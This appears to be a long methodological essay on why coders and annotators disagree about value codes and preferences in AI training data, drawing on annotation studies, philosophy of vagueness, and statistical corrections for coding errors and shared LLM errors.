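People choosing between chatbot answers can be about this unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this gap could easily be chance. The participants gave preferences rather than value codes, and their consistency can't be compared with agreement between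 people because everyone judged answers to their own questions.

The team responded by testing its model only on the "much better" preferences. If a value-coding team dropped its least stable codes in the same way, its dataset would look clearer than it is.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports that when people judged the same images twice, their answers correlated at 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Dividing 0.67 by 0.788, a standard correction for unreliable measurements, gives 0.85. So people differed from each other, but less than the 0.67 suggests. The study of social-influence labels in the previous section found a similar pattern.

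Having the same person repeat the coding can also reveal problems with a scheme. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert coded each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions.

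The expert who changed the labels had devised the scheme, so neither unfamiliarity with it nor differences between people can explain the changes. Vague codes could explain them, because the scheme named the functions but didn't define them. In one myth, 60% of the expert's new labels matched the label of a neighboring passage, compared with 25% expected by chance. Three families of language models showed much the same pattern. Shvets concludes that the scheme's neighboring stages are easy to confuse.

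A value-coding team could similarly count which codes each coder switches between. If most switches are between autonomy and care, the definitions of those two codes are the first thing to check. Switches scattered across the codebook would suggest inattention.

Coders' agreement with their own earlier scores limits how well they can agree with each other only if their standards stay the same. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored the same texts for subjectivity twice. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. Random inconsistency would not normally produce this, so they had probably moved toward a common standard. A repeat test should therefore use the same instructions both times, and coders shouldn't discuss the texts in between.

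### When people have no settled view

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether preference annotators have stable preferences. They study ratings, but their categories also apply well to value codes. Some annotators have no preference and answer because the task requires it. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. Some answers come from confusion or carelessness, and the rest reflect genuine preferences. A coder with no settled reading of response B might choose autonomy if they notice the question to the father, or care if they notice the gentle tone.

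Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts, or responses to such prompts, that the same annotator had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include reasonable behavior. In 70 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses differed and may have deserved different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In about 106 cases, annotators scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

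The three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words provide cleaner evidence. Scores within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also had 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these showed no real preference, 14 a constructed one, four a measurement problem, and one a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. The researchers sorted the cases partly by whether people could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the categories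 are interpretations. They also looked only at cases where the score had changed, so the shares don't show how common each type is.

The 18.6% figure from earlier, the share of prompts whose majority harm label changed once inconsistent annotators were removed, rests on a different measure:

inconsistency = variance of an annotator's scores within a harm theme / expected variance for random prompts scored by the same annotator

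This measure doesn't use repeated items. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy risks from severe ones will look less consistent than one who scores them all at 95. To get majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random, and some labels would change between any two such draws. An appendix reports 17 changed labels when only the more consistent annotators are kept and 11 when only the less consistent ones are, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

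The less consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made the prompts look more harmful overall. Removing inconsistent value coders could likewise change how common a value appears to be.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency, since annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They acknowledge that consistency checks miss annotators who interpret a term differently from others but always interpret it the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every repeat test.

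### Can a model predict which texts will divide coders?

Disagreement between annotators can be partly predicted from the text, which suggests that it isn't purely random. For each of eight common values, Homayounirad and colleagues trained a model to predict whether four annotators would disagree about an argument. They used the four annotators in the Touché23-ValueEval data who had annotated the most arguments in common. Their best model had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

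The team balanced its data by paraphrasing examples from the rarer class, so the score would be too high if the test data included paraphrases of training sentences. A model can also score well without recognizing ambiguity, partly by detecting whether a value is relevant at all. For example, four annotators will easily agree that an argument about museum opening hours has nothing to do with personal security.

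If the prediction is correct, that is evidence against carelessness being the only cause of disagreement. It gives little help in distinguishing the other causes, since vague codes, missing context and different readings could all make annotators disagree about particular texts.

The team also trained models to imitate each annotator and looked for arguments where the imitations disagreed. This should have worked if the annotators had stable, learnable differences in how they read arguments. The best F1 score was only 0.36, which is weak evidence against such differences because the models may have imitated the annotators poorly. Homayounirad and colleagues note that such disagreement can be mixed up with noise, and suggest asking annotators to discuss their labels or assess each other's reasons.

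### Judging each other's reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate labeling errors from real differences in reading in natural language inference, a task much simpler than value coding. An annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs, choosing as many labels as they wanted and writing a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own reason for it.

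According to the first sentence in one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each; according to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason. The team counted the label as an error, although two of the annotator's three colleagues accepted the reason.

Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own reasons, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. (The paper also says that 37.6% of the sentence pairs had self-identified errors. This must count every pair with a rejected reason, because 129 labels can't be spread over 188 pairs.)

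| Labels included | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All | 0.35 |
| Only those whose authors stood by their reasons | 0.50 |
| Only those whose reasons most colleagues accepted | 0.69 |

The 0.69 figure is partly circular, since removing minority views will nearly always raise agreement. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that mistakes caused some of the disagreement. But annotators reread their own reasons alongside their colleagues', so some may have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. Mistakes don't explain all of the disagreement, because annotators still disagreed substantially about the labels they stood by. The team chose sentence pairs that had divided earlier annotators, so these figures don't apply to ordinary data.

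The low starting figure also shows that allowing several labels doesn't guarantee agreement. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for identifying fallacies, accepts several alternative labels for the same passage because they can be equally valid. This is fairer to annotators who see different fallacies, but a team still has to find out whether those annotators would accept each other's labels.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models instead of people to write and score the reasons. The models produced reasons for almost every possible label, while the human annotators had averaged 1.76 labels per sentence pair. A plausible reason for a label is therefore weak evidence that a careful reader would choose it.

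The models gave reasons higher scores when they scored each one by itself. The larger Llama model gave its own reasons an average of 0.85 out of 1 in isolation, but 0.65 when it saw them together. People reviewing a colleague's value code may also rate it too highly if they don't see the alternatives.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the human judgments from *VariErr NLI* to find out where the disagreement came from. They modeled the chance that a judge would accept a reason as:

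log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + writer + judge + pairing of writer and judge

The item term is high for sentence pairs whose reasons nearly everyone accepts. The judge term measures how lenient a judge is in general, and the pairing term shows whether a judge is especially likely to accept a particular writer's reasons. If disagreement comes mainly from difficult items, the item term should vary most. If groups of annotators share a way of reading, the pairing term should vary a lot too.

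The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for writers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. That seems too strong. The largest term mostly reflects how strict each judge was, and a strict judge may read the sentences the same way a lenient one does. The pairings account for only about a tenth of the four variances combined. Some of them are annotators judging their own reasons, which could make the pairing term larger even if no two people shared a way of reading.

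These estimates are also imprecise because there were only four annotators. Chew and colleagues call their method "evidence toward, not a proof of" real variation. They recommend using more annotators, repeating judgments, and having the annotators label the same items.

### A study that would separate the causes

A team could combine these methods to study value codes in preference comparisons. It might choose 240 comparisons that divided coders in a pilot and 60 on which they nearly all agreed. Forty new coders would work independently on all 300. For each comparison, they would write a sentence about what the chosen response does that the rejected one doesn't, then code the value this difference expresses.

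The team would assign ten coders at random to each of four groups:

- The first group uses the original codebook, chooses one code, and sees only the prompt and the two responses.
- The second group gets clearer definitions and more examples, but no default rule for doubtful cases, which would raise agreement automatically.
- The third group can choose several codes and also marks the main one.
- The fourth group gets more context. For the diagnosis comparison, this could include what the father has said about wanting medical news.

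Six weeks later, every coder would recode 80 of the difficult comparisons and 20 of the clear ones, using the same instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, but 100 would give a more precise estimate for each coder, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

Coders would review each other's work only after the repeat test, so that their colleagues' reasons couldn't influence it. For each comparison, they would see all the codes and reasons, including their own, without names. The list would also include a few invented reasons for codes that nobody chose, to catch coders who approve almost anything. Coders would mark every code they found acceptable, then say which one they would choose now.

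Finally, people who hadn't seen the codes would compare the written reasons. If two coders both wrote "it lets him decide" but one chose autonomy and the other benevolence, the codebook is probably at fault. If one wrote "it lets him decide" and the other "it avoids frightening him", they noticed different things.

| Main cause | Group with higher agreement | Clear comparisons | Same coder after six weeks | Reasons behind conflicting codes |
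|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | None | Low agreement here too | Many changes | Hasty, or at odds with the code |
| Overlapping or vague codes | Clearer definitions | High agreement | Few or many changes | Same reason, different codes |
| Forced single code | Several codes | High agreement | Switches between the same values | Reasons mention more than one value |
| Missing context | Added context | High agreement | Few or many changes | Different guesses about the people involved |
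| Different but stable readings | None | High agreement | Few changes | Different reasons, which coders keep after review |
| No settled reading | None | High agreement | Many changes | Different reasons, most of which coders accept |

Several causes probably act together, but the results would still show roughly how much each contributes. Suppose coders in the first group agree with each other on 55% of the difficult comparisons and with their own earlier codes on 75%. Of the 45 points of disagreement between coders, 25 come from instability and 20 from stable differences. If clearer definitions raise agreement between coders to 70% while self-agreement stays at 75%, about 15 of those 20 points came from private interpretations of the codebook. That leaves at most five points that could reflect real differences in reading, and the coders' written reasons would help show whether they do.

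The team should also look at which comparisons each coder codes inconsistently. If these differ from coder to coder, the cause is more likely to be inattention or fatigue. If coders are consistent on the clear comparisons but all inconsistent on the same difficult ones, the cause is probably the texts themselves, which may not express any one value.

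## Can it be indeterminate which value a comparison expresses?

A comparison is indeterminate if no fact settles which value it expresses, however good the codebook and the coders are. When careful coders keep changing their codes for the same comparison, someone might say that it has no right code. They could be making any of four claims, and only some of these imply that the comparison is indeterminate.

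| Claim | In the diagnosis comparison | Does it leave a code with no right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The text expresses several values | Response B expresses both autonomy and care | No, if coders can list both |
| The value word has vague borders | Asking the father one question may or may not be enough to count as autonomy | Yes, in borderline cases, on most theories of vagueness |
| The choice doesn't reveal its reason | The annotator may have chosen B for its respect, its gentleness or its length | Not for the text, and the annotator may have had a definite reason that nobody recorded |
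| The values can't be ranked | Nothing settles whether honesty or care matters more here | Not for which values the text expresses, only for which matters more |

The claim about several values is the easiest to deal with, since the team can let coders list both "autonomy" and "care". That doesn't solve the other three problems, because a coder who can list any number of values still has to decide whether autonomy belongs on the list.

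### Vague words and contested words

"Autonomy" clearly applies to advice to let the father make every decision about his illness, and clearly doesn't apply to advice to lie to him. Many possibilities fall in between, such as asking him what he wants to know but then telling him everything anyway, or telling him everything but letting him choose the day. The ordinary meaning of the word doesn't determine where in this range it starts to apply.

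Supervaluation is a common account of vague words, and the philosopher John Broome uses it in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). On this account, a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true if it is true under all of them. If "response B expresses autonomy" is true under some and false under others, a coder who writes "autonomy" is neither definitely right nor definitely wrong. The team can choose one precise meaning in its codebook, for example by requiring that the response tell the user to act on the father's answer. It then has to tell readers which meaning it chose, because another would have been just as acceptable.

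Some disputes about a word are not about where its border lies. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, discussed concepts such as art and democracy, whose users argue endlessly about their proper use and have respectable arguments on every side. He gave five conditions for a concept of this kind:

- It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
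- People can reasonably put those parts in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

Gallie's illustration is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. The champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction or spin, and each team's supporters call their own team "the champions" and try to convert everyone else.

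Which of two responses expresses more autonomy seems to be indeterminate in some cases, because autonomy involves at least knowing the relevant facts and having control over what happens to you. If response A gives the user more of the facts and response B leaves the user more control, a coder who gives more weight to knowledge will find more autonomy in A, and one who gives more weight to control will find more in B. A sharper cutoff for what counts as autonomy wouldn't settle this, since the coders disagree about which response has more of it.

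Gallie argues that the supporters share a concept if all their styles descend from one exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all accept as showing the right way to play. This is his reply to the objection that they are confusing two different things, fast bowling and straight bowling. Because the exemplar's play had many features, its admirers can weigh them differently. For autonomy, the exemplar might be a patient who hears all the facts and then chooses a treatment. This patient has both knowledge and control, so people can admire the same case for different reasons and then disagree about the father.

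A team can avoid much of this problem by splitting the code, since coders could probably agree that A offers the father more knowledge and B more control. The team still can't settle by definition which of these should be called "autonomy", and readers who see only that word in a report will supply their own answer. Adding examples to the codebook may help less than usual, because Gallie argues that a proper use in one situation doesn't reliably show what is proper in the next. But two coders who use different definitions without realizing it don't meet his fifth condition, and a better codebook could fix their misunderstanding.

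### Could there be a right answer that nobody can know?

Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that borderline cases have answers. On his view, a collection becomes a heap at an exact number of grains, but nobody can know that number. The border depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated to trace, and slightly different usage would have moved it. Someone who guesses right about a borderline case could therefore easily have been wrong, so the guess isn't knowledge. If he is right, response B either expresses autonomy or doesn't, and when two coders disagree about it, one of them has made a mistake that no training could reveal.

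Williamson's view keeps the principle that every statement is true or false. But it is hard to believe that usage fixes an exact border even for "heap", and harder to believe that it does so for a value code that a team defined last month and only five people have applied. Williamson could reply that the code gets its border from the ordinary English word.

The dispute makes little practical difference to a coding team, because the team can't check its codes against an answer that nobody can know. It does affect what the team can claim. "The coders disagreed and neither was wrong" could be true under supervaluation, but Williamson would say it is false.

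### When neither value comes out ahead

If everyone agrees that response A expresses honesty and response B expresses care, coders can record both values even if nobody can say which matters more. They have to identify both values before they can see the conflict. A similar problem arises within coding when a codebook asks for the main value, as the *Value Imprint* codebook did, because the coder then has to judge, for example, whether a text expresses autonomy more strongly than care.

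Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that, contrary to what most people assume, two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose neither a legal career nor a philosophical one seems better. If they were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better than the philosophical one, but it doesn't seem to. So they aren't equally good either.

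Chang then argues that such things can still be comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. If Talentlessi improved in tiny steps until he was as creative as Michelangelo, no single step would seem big enough to make him incomparable with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they are what Chang calls "on a par".

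A team could apply the salary test to value codes. If response B expressed autonomy and care equally strongly, adding one more gentle phrase would make care the main value. If coders still can't choose after the addition, the two values were not equally strong before it.

Broome thinks vagueness explains these cases. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colors running from red to bluish purple. Colors at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colors at the purple end are definitely less red. In the middle, neither the color nor the orange is definitely redder, and choosing a slightly redder shade may not change that.

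Broome's main argument uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe journey in order to stay. The next day he changes his mind and accepts a more dangerous one. Each choice looks permissible, yet he ends up with a worse journey than he could have had. If "better" is vague, Broome can explain what went wrong. However one makes the word precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. The student therefore definitely made a wrong choice, though there may be no fact about which one it was. Broome finds no equally good explanation if something other than vagueness is the reason neither option is definitely better.

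Chang replies that hard comparisons don't behave like vague ones. Someone who has to sort Herbert, whose hair is thinning, as "bald" or "not bald" can settle the matter by tossing a coin, but a coin toss can't settle which of two acts is morally better. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains*, however, that the step-by-step argument about Talentlessi itself depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

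Chang has a point about the preference annotator's question, since a coin toss would not settle what the user should do about their father. Vagueness seems a better account of the coder's question, because the coder is judging how strongly a text expresses each value, not which value matters more. If two coders agree that response B expresses both values and that neither clearly predominates, they may have little left to disagree about. They could choose the main value by coin toss, as long as nobody later treats the result as a finding.

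Some philosophers apply a view like Williamson's to hard comparisons too, and say that one option must be better or the two must be equal, even if we can't know which. Chang replies that someone comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea can find that neither tastes better, and that slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. The drinker is the authority on what tastes better to them, so it is hard to see what fact they could be missing. This reply is less convincing for main values, because coders don't have that authority over what a text expresses.

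### What a choice shows about its reason

Even if coders could settle what response B expresses, they wouldn't know why the annotator chose it. W. V. Quine described a more general version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" if the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to fit. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no fact would make one of them right.

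A similar adjustment is possible with the annotator, who may value autonomy and believe that asking gives the father control, or value care and believe that asking will hurt him less. Either combination explains the choice. But Quine's argument can't explain why coders disagree about some codes more than others, because if it makes "autonomy" indeterminate, it makes "information" indeterminate too.

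Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more precise result. They represent what a person wants as a reward function R. A planner p turns these wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

Someone who knows π perfectly still can't work out R, because any R at all is compatible with it. It only takes a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Three simple combinations fit any behavior whatsoever:

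- The person wants nothing and would act the same way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the combination. Any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, and given a reasonable programming language, these three contain little else. A realistic account must also specify the person's biases in detail, so it is probably longer, although the paper argues for this without proving it. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account gives another account of about the same length.

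The same problem arises in preference training. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators tend to choose the response with the higher reward. If a developer reversed the sign of every reward and assumed that annotators tend to choose the response with the lower one, the model would predict the same choices. The choices alone therefore can't rule out that annotators reliably choose what they dislike. To rule it out, developers rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior.

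Annotators may still have real preferences, but their behavior can't reveal them without assumptions about how rationally they choose. This problem differs from an ordinary lack of data. Suppose response B has two more units of autonomy than A and one more unit of care, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. A reward difference of 2 could come from weights of 1 on autonomy and 0 on care, or 0 on autonomy and 2 on care. If we assume annotators choose fairly rationally, comparing responses that differ only in care would show which weights are right. Without that assumption, even unlimited comparisons wouldn't be enough.

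Suppose the annotator had explained their choice by writing, "He should decide how much he hears." That would make autonomy a much better guess than care, and make it less likely that they chose B for its length. It would also give coders another text to code. But writing a reason is also behavior, so coders can learn from it only if they assume that annotators report their reasons sincerely and accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In other work they cite, people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

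The explanation wouldn't settle what the text expresses either. Response B is still gentle, even if the annotator didn't notice.

### When principles conflict or favor neither response

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles leaves the choice between two responses to the annotator. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that collected public views on how AI should behave. The list includes being helpful, avoiding harm and protecting free speech. For each principle separately, GPT-4o judged which response followed it better, or that neither clearly did. The team then sorted the pairs into three groups:

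- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors one response, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

The data were 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favored neither response.

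Where there was consensus, human annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so 14.4% of the time when judging overall quality, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Annotators may have been following a value that wasn't on the list, or may have understood a principle differently from GPT-4o. In HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also departed from GPT-4o's consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%, while GPT-4o's own choices did so 0.65% of the time. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even judging whether a response rejects cruelty can require discretion.

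The results also depend on which principles are on the list. None of the 21 is simply to tell the truth. In the diagnosis comparison, "avoid harm" and "value individual liberty" might both favor response B, and if no principle favored A, the pair would count as consensus. Adding a principle about honesty could turn it into a conflict. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles may reduce indifference but will probably also create more conflict. So these categories describe how a pair relates to a particular list, and can't show that the pair itself is indeterminate.

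Nor does knowing which response the principles favor reveal the value behind the choice. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user says that having rich and poor people is just how America works. Five principles favored the chosen response, including equality, human rights and support for marginalized groups. The annotator may have cared about any of these, or none. (Only "avoid professional advice" favored the rejected response, which is odd because neither response gives any. Without that judgment, the pair would have counted as consensus.)

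Conflicts between principles are more informative about priorities. In HH-RLHF, annotators most consistently favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the lowest priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense in data collected to reduce harm. But they didn't favor any one principle in every conflict. People can evidently choose between competing values in particular cases without following a strict ranking, though this doesn't show that each case had a right answer.

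### Does disagreement show that there is no right code?

Coders can disagree about a comparison that has a right code, because they make mistakes or the coding rules are unclear, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a comparison is indeterminate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons are indeterminate, and two coders disagree on 50 of those and on 180 of the other 900. Someone who took every disagreement as a sign of indeterminacy would be wrong about 180 of the 230 disagreements, or 78%. They would also miss the 50 indeterminate comparisons on which the coders happened to agree.

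Evidence of indeterminacy would be stronger if the coders had the same information, understood each other's reasons, found both codes equally acceptable and couldn't name anything else that would help them decide. A team that found this pattern would have good reason not to treat either code as a mistake, although Williamson could still say that one code is right and nobody can know which.

Agreement doesn't rule out indeterminacy either, because coders who follow the same rule, written or unwritten, can agree even on borderline comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, even though behavior alone can't settle it, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Five coders with similar training could likewise share assumptions about autonomy. Coders trained elsewhere might agree just as closely with one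 another and still give response B a different code.

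## What can be concluded about a dataset from imperfect value codes?

Coding errors can badly distort the reported share of a value, even if every response has a right code. Suppose 300 of 10,000 responses, or 3%, really express justice. A coder detects 80% of these and wrongly marks 3% of the others:

| | Expresses justice | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded as justice | 240 | 291 | 531 |
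| Not coded as justice | 60 | 9,409 | 9,469 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The coder reports justice in 5.3% of responses, but only 45% of those codes are right. The 3% error rate applies to the 9,700 responses that don't express justice, so it produces 291 false cases, more than the 240 real ones the coder finds.

### Correcting the share

The share of real cases that a coder detects is called sensitivity, and the share of the others that the coder correctly leaves unmarked is called specificity. Together with the true share, they determine the observed share:

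observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0531 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 3%.

The correction is exact here because the error rates are known exactly. If the team had estimated specificity at 96% instead of 97%, the corrected share would be 1.7%. At 98% it would be 4.2%, and at 94% it would be negative. To estimate specificity to within about one percentage point, the team would have to check roughly 1,000 responses that don't express justice.

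Rarer values are even harder to count accurately. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. Finding no cases may be just as uninformative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge detected only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and the paper concludes that when such a judge reports a rate of zero, the result can't even put an upper limit on the true rate.

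The team also has to measure the error rates on a representative sample of responses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing this sample by the same random design as the main one. Error rates measured on a few clear-cut responses would make the correction too small.

### What if there is no trusted reference?

Sensitivity and specificity are only meaningful relative to a reference that establishes which responses really express justice. For value codes, the reference is usually a second set of codes from more careful people. If those people agree with each other at an alpha of 0.5, the correction will move the estimated share of justice responses towards what they would have reported, which may not be the true share. If it is indeterminate whether a response expresses justice, there is no true share for the correction to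 recover.

A team can still report a range when some responses are ambiguous. If 100 of 1,000 responses clearly express autonomy and a careful reader could defend either answer for another 100, the share expressing autonomy is between 10% and 20%. Dropping the ambiguous responses would give 11.1%, which looks precise but is near the bottom of the range.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean recommend such ranges in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Instead of having people read every text, they use disagreement among several language models to flag texts that are probably ambiguous, then correct for flagging errors with a random sample that people have reviewed. The range may be too wide to be useful if many texts are ambiguous, and reviewers may disagree about which readings are defensible.

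### Errors that hide differences and errors that create them

If justice appears in 4% of chosen responses and 2% of rejected ones, and the coder makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the observed shares are 6.1% and 4.5%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to about 1.5 because errors of this kind multiply any difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows this in a study of drug discovery. The ratio between the two shares also falls below its true value of 2.

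Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 3% of both chosen and rejected responses express justice, but chosen responses are longer and the coder tends to find justice in long responses. If the coder wrongly marks 5% of chosen responses and 3% of rejected ones, the observed shares are 7.3% and 5.3%. A reader would conclude that annotators prefer justice, even though the difference comes only from the coder's reaction to length.

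Correcting both groups with error rates from the rejected responses would increase the false gap from 1.9 points to 2.5. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar real case when a model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could reverse which one seemed more accurate. A value-coding team should therefore estimate error rates separately for chosen and rejected responses, and for each dataset it compares.

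Even highly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression using them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) had several language models label real tweets by legislators as civil or uncivil, then estimated how incivility differed by party. Republicans were slightly less uncivil according to the human labels but more uncivil according to all ten sets of model labels, and eight of those ten differences were statistically significant. Conclusions about a preference dataset could be wrong in the same way if a model coder's errors depended on the topic, the length of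 the response or which model wrote it.

### Coding with a language model

Researchers increasingly let language models do the coding because people can't read hundreds of thousands of texts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, for example, used one to label Schwartz's 19 values in social media posts so that people could reorder their feeds by value. (In the study by Epstein and colleagues, an untrained model matched individual readers of such posts slightly less well than other readers did.)

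A model that gives the same codes every time may still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers, and found two with repeat reliability above 0.95 that had severe position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. If a model is used to code which of two responses expresses more autonomy, a team can check for this bias by swapping the order of the responses.

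Agreement between several models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three models each wrongly code 3% of the 9,700 responses that don't express justice as expressing it. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will leave only about 26 false positives. If they all make the same mistakes, it will leave 291, and all three models will agree on every one.

Language models share many mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that, on average, both models in a pair misclassified 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies may not reduce this overlap much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used preference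 datasets, judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one.

A different kind of model can correct some of the errors that language models share. Five language models all mislabeled the same 298 tweets, and a version of RoBERTa trained on human labels got 182 of them right. A different kind of model won't always help, though, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two kinds of judge it compared tended to be wrong in the same places.

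Nakamura and colleagues question whether all of these are mistakes. They had 13 language models and three PhD students apply the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The students' alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable tasks and 0.28 in the other seven, and most models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched a student on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, but on only 66% when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the same ambiguous texts cause disagreement among both people and models, so a human label shouldn't automatically be preferred to a model's.

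That seems right for any one text. But the students were the study's authors and had no training in the codebooks, so they were an easy standard for the models to meet. Ambiguity alone also doesn't explain why the models' labels for tweets changed the comparison between parties. Models can be as reliable as people and still label ambiguous texts in a way that consistently favors one answer.

### Combining machine codes with a human sample

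A team can have a model code the whole dataset and people code a random part of it, then use the human codes to correct the total. The simplest version is called prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = model's share in the whole dataset − average of (model's code − human code) in the sample

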